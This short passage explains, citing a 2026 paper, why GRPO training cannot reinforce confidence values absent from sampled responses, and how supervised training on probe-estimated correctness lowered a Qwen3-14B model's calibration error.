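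*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. GRPO compares responses that the model has produced, so it can reinforce only the confidence values that appear in them. If all 32 responses to a question state 0.9, the right ones receive a reward of 0.99 and the wrong ones −0.81. The training then favours right answers, but it can't reinforce a confidence of 0.4 because no response states it. Supervised training avoids this problem because the developer supplies the confidence values. Starting from the same Qwen3-14B, the researchers used a probe to estimate how likely each answer was to be right and trained the model to state those estimates. This lowered its ECE to 0.031 on the kind of question it had trained on.
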